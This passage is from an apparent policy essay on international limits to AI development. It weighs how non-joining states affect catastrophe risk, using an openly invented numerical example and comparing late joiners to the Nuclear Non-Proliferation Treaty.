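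Finke, by contrast, accepts that some less capable states will stay out and asks how long members can safely wait. Even Scher and colleagues allow that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. The 4.2 years in the example is close to that length.

A partial limit can also make things worse, because it stops the governments most worried about AI and lets the least worried continue. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if today's leaders carry on, a figure that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept. Suppose also that a less careful refusing state would double that risk, and that safety research during the delay would halve it. The risk would then be back at 10 per cent, and members would have gained only the extra years. If the research achieved more than that, or the refusing state was no more reckless than today's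 leaders, the limit would be worth having. The doubling and halving are invented, but they show that the two sides need to argue about how much safety work members would do during the delay and how the refusing state would behave.

Supporters of delay can point to states that joined the NPT late. South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, France and China all stayed out for more than twenty years and then joined, mostly after their rivalries had eased or their governments had changed. Barnett likewise classes a state's refusal of inspections as reversible, but he classes algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. South Africa could still dismantle its bombs in 1990, and the delay did the treaty little harm, whereas a state that joined an AI limit after publishing a dangerous model could not take the model back.
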